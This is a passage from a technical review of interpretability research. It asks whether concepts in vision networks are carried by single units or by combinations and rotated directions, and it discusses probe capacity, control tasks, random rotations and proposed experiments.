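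Confusing them can distort an experiment's results. A step of (1, −1) raises C by 1 and lowers D by 1, the same change as adding two dogs and removing a third of the grass. Kim and colleagues take their steps along the classifier's vector, so the influence they measure for "dog" could include the effect of removing grass.

Some newer work therefore uses *pattern-based* concept vectors, which use regression to estimate the direction that encodes a concept. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) uses them throughout, and *SwordBench* (2026) compares them with other methods for steering image representations. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cites experiments in which these vectors matched a concept's direction more closely than classifier weights did when the data were noisy.

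According to the same study, these estimates become inaccurate when concepts occur together. If three quarters of the dogs are on grass and three quarters of the patches without dogs are on bare floor, the estimate for the layer with units C and D changes from (1, 0) to (2.5, 1.5), although the units themselves haven't changed. The probe's weights of 1 and −1 would still detect dogs perfectly. A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing images in which dogs and grass vary independently.

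The number of units a probe weights can therefore differ from the number that carry the signal. In the layer with units C and D, the probe needs two units even though only one carries the dog signal. Conversely, if ten units all carry the same clean signal, a probe trained to use few units needs only one. Haufe and colleagues conclude that sparse weights don't imply a sparse code, and that dense weights can recover a signal found in a single channel.

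The 8 or 16 filters that Fong and Vedaldi count are therefore the filters needed to read a concept, which may differ from the filters that carry it. They found that large weights usually go to good single detectors, but this doesn't settle whether the two sets differ, because they first set negative weights to zero, which would remove a cancelling unit such as D.

### One layer, several kinds of code

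The gap can also vary greatly between attributes within a single layer. Parde, Colón and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes*, examined a 101-layer convolutional network trained to recognise people from more than 5.7 million photographs. They tested the 512 units of its second-to-last layer on 22,248 images of 3,531 people.

The researchers repeatedly drew random sets of units, from all 512 down to two, and measured how well each set could identify people, classify their gender and estimate the angle of the head. For identity, they compared the units' activations for pairs of images, without training a probe. The score is the chance that two images of the same person have more similar activations than two images of different people, so guessing gives 0.5. For gender and head angle, they trained linear models on images of some people and tested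 them on images of others.

They also calculated how much of the variation in each unit's activation each attribute explains. The table includes the identity score for 16 units from an earlier version of the study, *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, by Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020).

| | Identity | Gender | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result with all 512 units | about 1.0 | 91.1% correct | 7.35 degrees of error |
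| Result with fewer units | 0.95 with 16, 0.80 with 4, 0.72 with 2 | declines steadily | at chance with 32 |
| Average variation explained in one unit | 69.1% | 0.45% | 0.20% |
| Most variation explained in any unit | 76.1% | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| Units with a statistically detectable effect | 100% | 71.5% | 54.7% |

A researcher might call the layer's code sparse after testing only identity, which a handful of units can predict fairly well, but would call it distributed after testing only viewpoint, which dozens of units together predict no better than chance. Parde and colleagues conclude that either label is meaningful only for a specified attribute.

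Identity doesn't fit the usual idea of a sparse code either. The sets of units were chosen at random, so the layer has no special few that recognise people. Every unit helps, and the units contribute different information, since 95% of the correlations between pairs of units are below 0.17 in size. Parde and colleagues compare this to recognising a dog from either its tail or its snout. Performance on identity improves a great deal between two units and 512 even though each unit is highly informative, whereas performance on viewpoint improves because each unit alone is nearly useless.

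The difference between the variation explained by identity (69%) and by gender (less than 1%) is somewhat exaggerated. With 3,531 people and about six images of each, identity would explain around 16% of the variation even in a unit that produced random numbers. The figure for identity also includes everything that gender explains, because a person's gender label is the same in every image. Neither effect comes close to accounting for a difference this large.

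Parde and colleagues then used principal component analysis to look for directions that separate the attributes. This method rotates the axes so that the first captures as much of the variation as possible, the next as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Identity was concentrated in roughly the first 150 components, gender in components 150 to 200, and viewpoint in those after 200. Each unit was about equally similar to components from all three groups. The attributes are therefore mixed in the units but largely separate along other axes, much like dogs and warmth in the layer with units A and B. A second face-recognition network with a different architecture gave the same results.

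Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) seem to disagree. In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, they found that only a subset of the units in a face-recognition network was selective for identity. These units could also distinguish new faces, and manipulating the network showed that they mattered for recognition.

Part of the difference may come from how each group defines an identity unit. Parde and colleagues had already argued that a search for strong responses to particular people would find "identity-tuned" units in their network too, but would miss the information in weaker responses. A unit can help distinguish thousands of people even if it doesn't detect any particular person.

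## Probe capacity as an explanation of the gap

A probe that combines 256 filters has 256 weights to adjust, whereas Network Dissection's method picks one filter and keeps its cutoff fixed. When labelled images are limited, this extra freedom can affect the single-unit gap in two ways.

Probe capacity could explain the gap in two ways. The better known is *overfitting*, in which the probe adjusts its weights to accidents of its training images, raising its score on those images and lowering it on new ones. The other is *construction*, in which the probe builds a detector that the network lacks. Suppose a layer has one unit for red things and another for round things, and no later unit combines them. A probe can detect tomatoes by adding the two activations and setting a cutoff that neither reaches alone. Because the rule is sound, it also works on tomatoes the probe has never seen.

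Fong and Vedaldi scored both methods on validation images, so overfitting can't explain why combinations usually did better. A combination has more weights to fit, so overfitting would lower its score on held-out images more than a single filter's, and it probably made the gap smaller. Construction could explain the gap, because a detector that the probe built, rather than found in the network, can also do well on held-out images.

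### How many meaningless labellings a probe can fit

In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how easily a linear classifier can fit labels that mean nothing. Take N images and give each a yes or no by tossing a coin. There are 2ᴺ possible labellings. If the images are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three of them lying on one line, a classifier with *d* trained numbers can fit

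2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, *d* − 1)]

of them perfectly, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n.

A probe on two units has two weights and a constant, so *d* is 3. It can fit all 8 labellings of three images, 14 of the 16 labellings of four, and 32 of the 64 labellings of six. With 256 weights and a constant, *d* is 257, and the probe can fit any labelling of up to 257 images and half of all labellings of 514. The share it can fit drops sharply, from more than 99% for 450 images to less than 0.1% for 600.

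| Probe | Trained numbers | Fits every labelling of | Fits half the labellings of |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit with its own weight and constant | 2 | 2 images | 4 images |
| Sixteen units | 17 | 17 images | 34 images |
| All 256 units | 257 | 257 images | 514 images |
| All 256 units, with a separate weight at each of 169 positions | 43,265 | 43,265 images | 86,530 images |

The first two rows assume that the researcher chose the units beforehand. Picking the best of 256 units gives the single-unit method only a little more freedom. For 20 images, the 256 units together can fit at most 10,240 of about a million possible labellings, or about 1%, while the full probe can fit them all.

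The average Broden scene has only 38 images. A full probe trained on these and 38 images of other scenes could fit all 76 perfectly, even with shuffled labels. The same is true of any concept with fewer than 100 examples, if the probe trains on an equal number of images without it. A perfect training score on such a concept is no evidence that the layer encodes it. Capacity is less of a concern for objects, which average 491 images, and hardly a concern for colours, which average 59,250.

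These comparisons apply only loosely to Fong and Vedaldi's experiments. For classification, they drew the images without the concept from the rest of Broden, so a probe may have seen many more than 200 different images, which makes an exact fit harder. For segmentation, the probe has no constant term, and each image supplies 169 positions, so even 20 images provide 3,380 examples. But neighbouring positions in one photograph are much alike, so these examples provide far less information than 3,380 independent ones would.

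### What new images from the same collection leave in

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) give figures for both effects in *Probing the Probes*. They probed a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 148 of Broden's object concepts. They trained each probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without, using a separate weight for every channel at every position, about 100,000 in all. All 148 probes fitted their training images perfectly, as Cover's count predicts for any labels. Their average accuracy on new images was 81%, so overfitting accounts for most or all of the 19-point drop. In a repeated experiment, giving each channel one weight for all positions cut the number of weights by a factor of 49 and raised accuracy on new images from 82.9% to 84.8%.

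To find out what explains the remaining accuracy, they trained a second set of probes without any images of the object. For "horse", they collected 50 horseless images that the first probe had misclassified as horses and trained a new probe to separate these from other horseless images. They then tested it on images that did contain horses. Across the 148 concepts, such probes averaged 74%. Guessing gives 50%, so the new probes kept about three quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage over guessing. The two probes for a concept also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

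Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on things that merely occur with the concept, such as pasture. They are probably right, but scenery may not account for all of the 74%. Some of the misclassified images may have shown cows, whose legs and hides are reasonable evidence for a horse-like animal.

They also pasted new backgrounds behind the objects, and the ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1%. Part of this fall may be due to pasting, which produces odd pictures that the network itself may process poorly. They didn't test single channels, so the study doesn't show how the new backgrounds would affect the gap. Single-channel accuracy could fall too, for example if the best single "horse" detector were a filter that responds to pasture.

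Held-out images also share the peculiarities of the collection they come from. Broden takes its texture labels from just one of its five source datasets, so a classification probe for "dotted" could gain accuracy by recognising that dataset's style of photograph. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) stopped using Broden in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* after finding that probes trained on it did not work well on ImageNet images.

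*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) applies a stricter test, changing the setting, to 46 vision models and ten concepts. For number, the settings are handwritten digits, raised fingers and rendered spheres. Within a setting, a direction could nearly always separate the concept at least partly, but the directions could be completely different from one setting to the next. If the direction that separates three fingers from five fails on spheres, the probe probably detects something about hands, even though it would pass a held-out test on more pictures of hands.

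### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve without help from what the network has learned. They used ELMo, a language model, and probes that assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For their *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. ELMo did not learn these random labels in training, so the probe must memorise them word by word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

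A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Both sets of scores come from held-out sentences, so good generalisation doesn't rule out a large contribution from the probe. Hewitt and Liang add that the usual practice of reducing the difference between training and test scores isn't enough to make a probe selective.

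Their control depends on the same words appearing in the training and test sentences. Photographs don't recur like this, and recent vision studies have instead given each image a random label. In *To See or To Please* (2026), probes trained on such labels averaged 47.8% to 48.6% accuracy on held-out data in three vision-language models, and no layer exceeded 53%. Guessing gives 50%. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports accuracies of 10.4% for shuffled object categories and 4.7% for shuffled dog breeds in LLaVA-NeXT's image representations.

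Results like these can reveal a leak between training and test images, but they can't measure a probe's capacity, because no probe, however large, can predict random labels better than chance for images it hasn't seen. A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control would give every image in a group the same random label, for example by labelling half of all scene categories "yes" and the rest "no", and then test on new photographs from the same categories. A full probe could learn many such groupings if the layer separates the scenes well, but a single unit could learn very few. The difference between their scores would be a gap for an arbitrary concept that training gives no network a reason to encode.

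Even this version would mainly detect memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser. A probe that is bad at memorising hundreds of arbitrary groups can still be good at combining red with round. The control score also depends on the model being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one.

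### Charging the probe for its effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the first few labels take one bit each. The sender and receiver then train identical probes on the labels sent so far and use them to predict the next batch. Each new label takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well therefore requires many bits in total.

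Suppose there are 100 labels, half of them "yes". A single-unit probe settles after 10 images and is then right 80% of the time, with matching confidence. Its description length is 10 + 90 × 0.72, or about 75 bits. The full probe guesses for the first 50 images and is then right 90% of the time, so its description length is 50 + 50 × 0.47, or about 73 bits. The full probe ends up 10 points more accurate, but the description lengths are almost equal because it needs more labels before it does better than guessing. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (2023) extends this method to several kinds of probe, so that the best kind can change as the data grow. The extended method would suit this dispute well, with a single unit, a few units and a whole layer as the choices.

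Description length can show that a gap depends on a great many labels or a complicated probe. It can't detect when the probe builds the concept itself with a simple rule, since the tomato rule has only two weights and a cutoff and would take few examples to learn. It may also penalise a concept that the network encodes across so many units that a probe needs a lot of data to find it.

### Untrained networks

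A network with random weights has learned no concepts, so whatever a probe reads from it must come from the image, the architecture and the probe's own training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained linear probes on an untrained AlexNet, using artificial images whose shape, texture and colour they could vary independently. Probes on the last convolutional layer identified colour perfectly. On images of large letters drawn with small copies of another letter, they identified the large letter and the small letter each more than 60% of the time, where guessing among the 23 letters gives 4.3%.

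Ordinary photographs are much harder. In *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), linear classifiers on the last AlexNet layer tested chose the correct ImageNet category out of 1,000 for 13.5% of images with random weights and 49.6% with trained ones. Guessing would give 0.1%. Training helps a lot, but random weights already reach over a quarter of the trained score. The random-weight score also depends on how the weights are set. *Cross Pixel Optical Flow Similarity for Self-Supervised Learning* (2018) lists 14.1% at conv5 for the standard choice and 20.6% after rescaling. These classifiers use roughly 9,000 to 10,000 activations per layer, far more than Fong and Vedaldi's 256 averages, so a Net2Vec-style probe on random filters might do worse.

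Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one would be a mistake, though, because a trained network may still represent and use colour even if colour was perfectly readable before training. The useful figure for the dispute about units is the single-unit gap in the untrained network, which can't reflect a learned code. None of these three studies reports that gap.

### Fewer units, and a fairer single unit

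Limiting a probe to *k* units brings its capacity closer to that of a single unit. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses this approach, called sparse probing, on language models. Konz and colleagues applied it to ResNet-18 networks trained on a tenth of ImageNet, probing for snakes and for places where fine detail gives way to smooth areas. Halfway through training each probe, they set all but the *k* largest weights to zero, then continued training the rest.

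The limited probes detected both concepts to some extent, but did much worse than the full probes. Nearly all the training images with the most or least influence on the limited snake probes had a honeycomb texture, similar to scales. A few units may therefore have been enough to detect scales but not snakes. The evidence is thin, since it covers two concepts and only 20 test images for one of them.

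The number of units a concept seems to need also depends on how the researcher picks them. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compares picking units by their weight in a full probe, which is close to Fong and Vedaldi's method, with picking those whose average activation differs most between examples and non-examples. Picking by weight worked better for the smallest sets, but picking by activation difference generally overtook it somewhere between 5 and 10 units.

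A small *k* does not prevent construction either, since the tomato example needs only two units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes a real case in language models, in which probes on neurons detected particular pairs of adjacent words with an average score of 0.988 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), although no neuron was specific to any of the pairs.

A fair comparison may require making the single-unit probe more flexible as well as limiting the combination. Fong and Vedaldi's single-filter probe could in effect learn a cutoff in classification, but its cutoff was fixed in segmentation. They also ran a segmentation probe with one filter and a learned weight, but this didn't make up for the fixed cutoff, because the weight multiplies an already binary map and a positive weight leaves the same grid positions marked. A learned cutoff would show how much of the gap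 comes from the 0.5% rule and the ceiling it sets on a unit's IoU. It wouldn't equalise capacity, because the combination would still have 255 more weights.

Rerunning the *k*-unit probe on randomly rotated axes comes closest to equalising probe capacity. The probe has the same number of weights, the same choice of 256 axes and the same information. If eight units detect dogs better than eight rotated axes do, the number of weights can't be the reason. In language models, de Varda and colleagues found that linear probes concentrated their weights on fewer units than randomly rotated axes. But a rotation that scattered red and round over many axes would also make them harder to combine, so this control tests whether the units are special but can't determine whether the probe constructs the concept from simpler features.

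### Whether later layers read the same combinations

The possibility that the probe constructs the concept itself would be less of a worry if a linear probe could only do what the network's own layers do. After conv5 and a pooling step, AlexNet has a layer of 4,096 units, each of which starts by computing a weighted sum, as a linear probe does. A later unit could therefore learn to read something similar to nearly any direction that the probe can read. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) also found that categories become easier to separate linearly with every layer, and attributes this to the linear classifier at the end of the network. On this argument, the probe is too weak to construct the concept itself, and whatever it finds is also available to the network.

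Linear probes are weak compared with probes that have a hidden layer, and Hewitt and Liang found them far more selective. But the results for 148 perfectly fitted concepts show that a linear probe isn't weak when it has many weights and few images to fit.

The more important step in the argument is from what later layers *could* read to what they do read. Hermann and Lampinen's trained networks are a good test of this step because the researchers knew which features were useless. When they trained AlexNet to classify shapes, colour and texture were unrelated to the right answer. Both became harder to read than before training, and harder still in later layers, but probes could still identify them above chance. Training therefore tends to weaken features the network doesn't need, which supports the reply a little, but a probe can still read them.

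Kim and colleagues' test checks this more directly by taking a small step along the probe's direction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues ran it for "dog" in ResNet-50, which has 117 dog breeds among its 1,000 categories. At one late layer, the step raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time and those of most other categories about half the time, as expected if the direction were unrelated to them. This suggests that the layers after it do respond to something in the dog direction. But at several other late layers, dog breeds showed no clear rise. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues think the directions there matched the concept poorly even though the activations were easy to separate.

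*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) also checks that its probes respond to the concept rather than to statistics of the dataset, and that the probes' directions affect the models' output. These checks are a better defence than the general argument about linear layers, but researchers have to repeat them for each concept and layer.

### An experiment with matched capacity

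No published study seems to have applied all these controls to a comparison like Fong and Vedaldi's. One could do so with their networks and images:

1. Choose Broden concepts with at least 300 training images, and add as many without the concept. The total of 600 is more than a 256-filter probe can fit by chance. Test on new images, on swapped backgrounds and on photographs from another collection.
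2. Give every probe the same activations, with no fixed cutoff, and let each learn its own weights and constant.
3. For *k* = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256, choose the units by one rule on the training images and retrain the weights. For *k* = 1, try all 256 units.
4. Repeat this on at least 20 random rotations of the layer and on several untrained copies of the network. With all 256 axes, rotation shouldn't change the score, which provides a check on the code.
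5. Repeat it with random labels for whole scene categories, and record description length as well as accuracy.
6. For each concept with a gap, step along the direction of the full probe and measure the effect on related outputs.

| Result | Likely explanation of the gap |
|---|---|
| It disappears when the single unit learns its own cutoff | The 0.5% rule |
| It is as large for random scene groupings | The probe's capacity to memorise |
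| It is as large in untrained copies | Construction from generic features |
| It is larger after training, and a few units do nearly as well as all, but a few rotated axes don't | A small group of units carries the concept |
| It is larger after training, and rotated axes do as well as units for every *k* | The concept lies along a direction with no special tie to the units |

The tomato objection would still apply to the last two rows, because training could improve the units for red and round without joining them. The sixth step only partly addresses this, because if the network used red and round separately to recognise fruit, moving along their sum would still raise the scores for fruit. To show that the network uses the combination, a researcher would have to find a later unit that responds much more to red and round together than to either alone.

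## Rotating the basis: whether neuron axes beat other axes

If units have no special status, a direction chosen at random should be as easy to interpret as a unit. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images the network had not seen in training and found which ones activated each unit most and which had the highest values along each random direction.

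Szegedy et al. (2013) compared the images that most strongly activated a single unit with those that most strongly activated a random direction, meaning a random weighted combination of the layer's units. In a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the top digits for one unit shared a diagonal stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, tested with photographs, the top images for a random direction again seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit. The researchers concluded that the units' axes are no better than random ones for inspecting a layer, and that "the space, rather than the individual units" contains the meaning.

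The study has no score for how well a set of images fits together, so the conclusion rests on the researchers' impressions. Some of their descriptions are also either-or statements that many sets of digits would fit. They describe one unit as sensitive to an upper round stroke or a lower straight one, and one random direction as sensitive to an upper straight stroke or a lower round one.

### Rotating AlexNet's last convolutional layer

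Bau and colleagues counted matching concepts rather than relying on impressions. They took the 256 conv5 units of an AlexNet trained on Places, applied a random rotation, and scored each rotated axis against the concepts in the Broden dataset as if it were a unit. The number of different concepts with a matching axis fell by 80%. If most directions matched some concept, the rotation should have changed which concepts the axes matched but not how many.

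They also tried partial rotations. Any rotation of 256 axes consists of a separate turn in each of 128 planes, and a partial rotation goes the same fraction of the way through each turn. The further they turned the axes, the fewer concepts matched. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on an AlexNet trained on Places365 and ten times on one trained on ImageNet. The number of matches fell in both networks, but it fell further in the Places365 network, which started with more matches.

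The count can fall by 80% without the axes matching concepts 80% less well. An axis counts only if its IoU exceeds 0.04, so one whose IoU falls from 0.05 to 0.039 drops out entirely. The method also counts each concept only once, so the total would fall if many rotated axes matched the same few concepts. The rotated layer still matched a fifth as many concepts as the original, so random directions sometimes match a concept.

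The fall can't be due to lost information, because the next layer could reverse the rotation exactly. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether later layers can learn from rotated activations. They froze an AlexNet up to the pooling step after conv5, reset the three layers above it, and retrained those on Places365. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% when the retrained layers received the original activations, and to 51.7% when they received rotated ones. The top layers can therefore learn the task almost equally well from axes that match far fewer concepts.

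This depends on rotating the activations after ReLU. In the two-unit example at the start, the rotated axis V had a value of −4 for the car. A ReLU applied after the rotation would turn this into 0, and no later layer could recover the original value. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested rotation before ReLU on a small convolutional network that was 92% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They rotated a layer just before its ReLU, froze it, and retrained the layers above. Accuracy fell considerably, and when they did this to one layer after another, the network did about as badly as if those layers had kept random weights.

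The two results answer different questions. Someone analyzing a layer can rotate its activations without losing information, but the network couldn't have used arbitrary axes to compute them. Brown and colleagues' experiment gives a reason why the units' axes would matter to the network's computation, but it doesn't test whether those axes match concepts.

### Why top images and IoU disagree

Szegedy and colleagues looked at the few images that activated each direction most strongly, while IoU is measured over every image with relevant labels. Zhou and colleagues show how much this matters by comparing the best unit for each of five concepts with the best rotated axis. For most of these concepts, the unit had a higher IoU and more consistent top images. For heads, the rotated axis's top images also looked highly consistent, but its IoU was lower than the unit's. Someone who saw only the top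 images could have mistaken the axis for an equally good head detector.

The top images for almost any direction tend to look alike because images with similar activations get similar scores. If a direction has length 1, two images whose activations are a distance *d* apart can differ by at most *d* in their value along it, so any near neighbour of the top-scoring image will score nearly as high. A trained network gives similar activations to similar images, so the top of the ranking will often contain several images of the same kind, especially with MNIST, which has only ten kinds of digit.

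This reasoning doesn't apply further down the ranking, where images can reach the same total in many ways. A rotated axis might reach a total of 5 from a head, from grass and sky together, or from a dozen weak responses. These false alarms lower the IoU but don't appear among the top images.

The studies may also disagree because they examined different layers. Szegedy and colleagues refer only to "high level units", and the axes of AlexNet's fully connected layers could differ from those of conv5. But the head example comes from a single layer, so the choice of measure alone can produce this kind of disagreement.

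### What beating a random rotation shows

Units that beat a random rotation are better than typical directions, which is a low standard. A unit is usually inactive at most positions in an image. A rotated axis is a randomly weighted sum of all 256 units' responses, so it is almost always nonzero, and any one unit contributes little to it.

Suppose a layer has 256 units, each tracking exactly one of 256 independent concepts that have equal variance. Each unit's correlation with its concept is 1. After a random rotation, an axis's correlation with a concept equals its weight on that concept's unit, which typically has a magnitude of about 1/16. For a given concept, even the best of the 256 rotated axes usually reaches a correlation of about 0.18.

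Now suppose the units mix the concepts in equal amounts, in pairs or in groups of sixteen, in a way that some rotation could undo.

| Concepts mixed in each unit | Best unit | Best axis after a random rotation | Best combination of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

The units beat the random rotation in every row, even when each unit mixes sixteen concepts equally. They would lose their lead only if each mixed about thirty or more. Real concepts aren't independent, and IoU isn't a correlation, so these figures don't carry over to AlexNet. But they show that comparing units with a random rotation can make the units look good even when far better axes exist.

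Partial rotations don't solve this problem, because they also turn the axes randomly. Specifying a rotation of 256 axes takes 32,640 angles, so a random rotation has almost no chance of moving towards a particular better set of axes. The steady fall in matches therefore doesn't show that the units are the best axes, or even the best nearby. To find that out, researchers have to search for better axes.

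### Searching for a better rotation

In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) ran the search closest to Network Dissection's test, but they learned a rotation instead of drawing one at random. They started from the idea that some concepts exclude one another. A patch of a red car is not also a plane or the sky, so if car, plane and sky each have their own axis, only one of the three axes should respond strongly to a patch.

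They started with the units' own axes and adjusted them without labels so that few axes would respond at each position, at least one would respond clearly, and none would stay inactive throughout. They then labelled the axes with Broden and measured IoU on held-out images.

They summarised each set of axes with two scores, both defined as areas under curves. The first is equivalent to the sum of all the axes' IoUs. The second is equivalent to the sum of the best IoU for each concept, so extra axes for the same concept don't raise it. The learned rotation beat the units on the first score in all four networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet18 and a version of VGG16). On the second, it was clearly ahead in ResNet18 but about level with the units in VGG16. Part of its advantage therefore came from having several good axes for the same concept.

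The comparison also unfairly favours the learned axes, because Doumanoglou and colleagues used learned cutoffs for them but gave each unit the fixed 0.5% cutoff from Network Dissection. The fixed cutoff limits the IoU that a unit can reach on a large concept, so some of the improvement may come from the cutoffs rather than the rotation. Scoring the units with learned cutoffs too would have shown how much of the improvement came from the cutoffs.

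Better axes were not easy to find, either. When the researchers left out the penalty for inactive axes in two of the networks, the total for all axes fell well below that of the original units.

A rotation may also be too restrictive, since it keeps all axes at right angles. To check this, Doumanoglou and colleagues trained a linear probe for each of 660 objects and parts in two networks whose last convolutional layers have 512 units. The average angle between two probe directions was 85.7 degrees in ResNet18 and 88.2 in VGG16. They take this as support for right angles, but the support is weak because random directions in 512 dimensions are also within a few degrees of a right angle. The smallest angles were 45.5 and 57.7 degrees, respectively, so some concepts had quite similar directions. A rotation also has only 512 axes, too few to give each of the 660 directions its own.

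*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, a 2025 follow-up, no longer requires the directions to be at right angles. It reports that its directions often match concepts substantially better than those from principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation, two standard methods that also work without labels. The latter describes activations as sums of a few patterns with no negative values.

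### Clusters of similar images

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for better directions by clustering images with similar activations and using the centre of each cluster as a direction. They scored each unit or direction by the visual similarity of its top five images, using a measure based on another network.

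They checked this approach against data from an earlier experiment. People in that experiment saw images that activate a unit strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. The similarity measure predicted their choices fairly well for units in the early layers of a ResNet50, but less well for units in later layers. The researchers therefore focused on an early layer with 256 units, in a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10.

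The cluster directions scored higher than the units, whether there were 128, 256 or 512 of them. They also did better in a simulation of the human task, even with images from the middle of a direction's range, which makes the result stronger than one based only on top images. The improvement was largest when the similarity measure compared colours and smallest when it compared categories, so the result is better evidence about simple visual properties than about concepts such as dogs.

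However, people had judged only units, so the score's agreement with people may not carry over to cluster directions. These directions are chosen by grouping similar activations, and such groups are likely to contain similar-looking images anyway. Klindt and colleagues found that clusters also scored higher than units by a similar margin in an untrained network. Training shifted what the directions responded to from colours towards categories.

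They also added pairs of units together and checked whether the sum scored higher than the better of the two. Many pairs scored lower, but a good fraction scored higher. The highest-scoring units gained the least from being paired, which suggests that searching for combinations is most useful for the units that are hardest to interpret alone.

### Asking people about both

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) had people judge directions as well as units. They chose 80 units each from ResNet50 and VGG16. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activate it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to find ten directions in the activations of the unit's layer. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

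Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the unit or direction and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images belonged with the strong set. In the first experiment, they could sometimes choose by elimination. If all the weak images showed monkeys, for example, they could pick the image without a monkey. The later experiments used weak images from categories similar to those of the strong ones, although the researchers say this only partly solved the problem.

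| Experiment | Correct with units | Correct with directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Guessing gives 50%, so people could usually tell what the units responded to, but they did better with the directions in all three experiments. Scores for directions also rose in deeper layers, while scores for units showed no reliable trend. The choice of axes also affected which network seemed easier to understand. ResNet50 scored significantly higher than VGG16 when people judged directions, but the two scored about the same when people judged units.

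This is the most direct evidence that better axes than the units exist, but it has limits. The strong images came from the top 150 for each unit or direction, so the results don't cover weaker responses, where the rotated head detector failed. The researchers also fitted each direction to 300 images from the collection they used for testing, whereas the units were fixed in advance. They didn't include random directions, so the study can't show how much the units or the fitted directions improve on them.

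Their measurements give a hint about this. Colin and colleagues scored how closely each direction lined up with a single unit, from 0 for equal weights on every unit to 1 for all the weight on one. The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. These directions are far from single units: in a layer of 256 units, a direction with equal weights on 100 units and none on the rest would score 0.40. But a direction whose weights are the absolute values of random draws from a normal distribution would score only about 0.2, so the directions that people found easier to understand were closer to the units' axes than such random directions.

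### Rotation tests on transformers

No published study seems to have rotated the units of a vision transformer and counted how many concepts still match. The result would probably depend on where the researchers applied the rotation. The residual stream has no activation function acting on each axis separately, so a rotation there might eliminate few matches. A rotation inside an MLP block could eliminate more, because an activation function does act on each unit there.

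Tests on language models fit this expectation. De Varda and colleagues found that the units' axes beat random rotations. In the residual stream, by contrast, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that the axes of separately trained models differ by what looks like a random rotation.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests, without concept labels, whether activations cluster around the directions that an activation function treats differently from others. When those directions were not the units' axes, the activations clustered around them rather than around the axes. An axis can therefore be special because of how the network computes, whether or not it matches a concept that people can name.

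### Why this is compatible with Net2Vec

Network Dissection's rotation test favours single units and Net2Vec's results favour combinations, but they compare units with different things. Bau and colleagues compared them with random combinations, while Fong and Vedaldi compared them with combinations trained to detect a particular concept. A unit can easily do better than a random combination and worse than a trained one. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) presents both findings together, saying that neurons give a more interpretable basis than random axes but that a concept still involves several neurons.

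Net2Vec's use of about 16 filters to outline objects doesn't create a conflict either, because the units in the earlier example beat a random rotation even when each concept was spread evenly over that many. David Bau, who co-wrote *Network Dissection*, also acknowledges to students in *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2024) that some neurons seem to encode specific concepts but many others have no clear match.

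The two results together also predict that a random rotation should widen the single-unit gap, because it makes the best single axis worse but doesn't change what a linear probe over the whole layer can detect. In the example with two concepts per unit, the gap would grow from 0.29 to 0.82. Researchers could test this with Net2Vec's classification probe. The segmentation probe would be less suitable, because a rotation before its fixed cutoffs would change the information it receives.

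## Whether separately trained networks learn the same units

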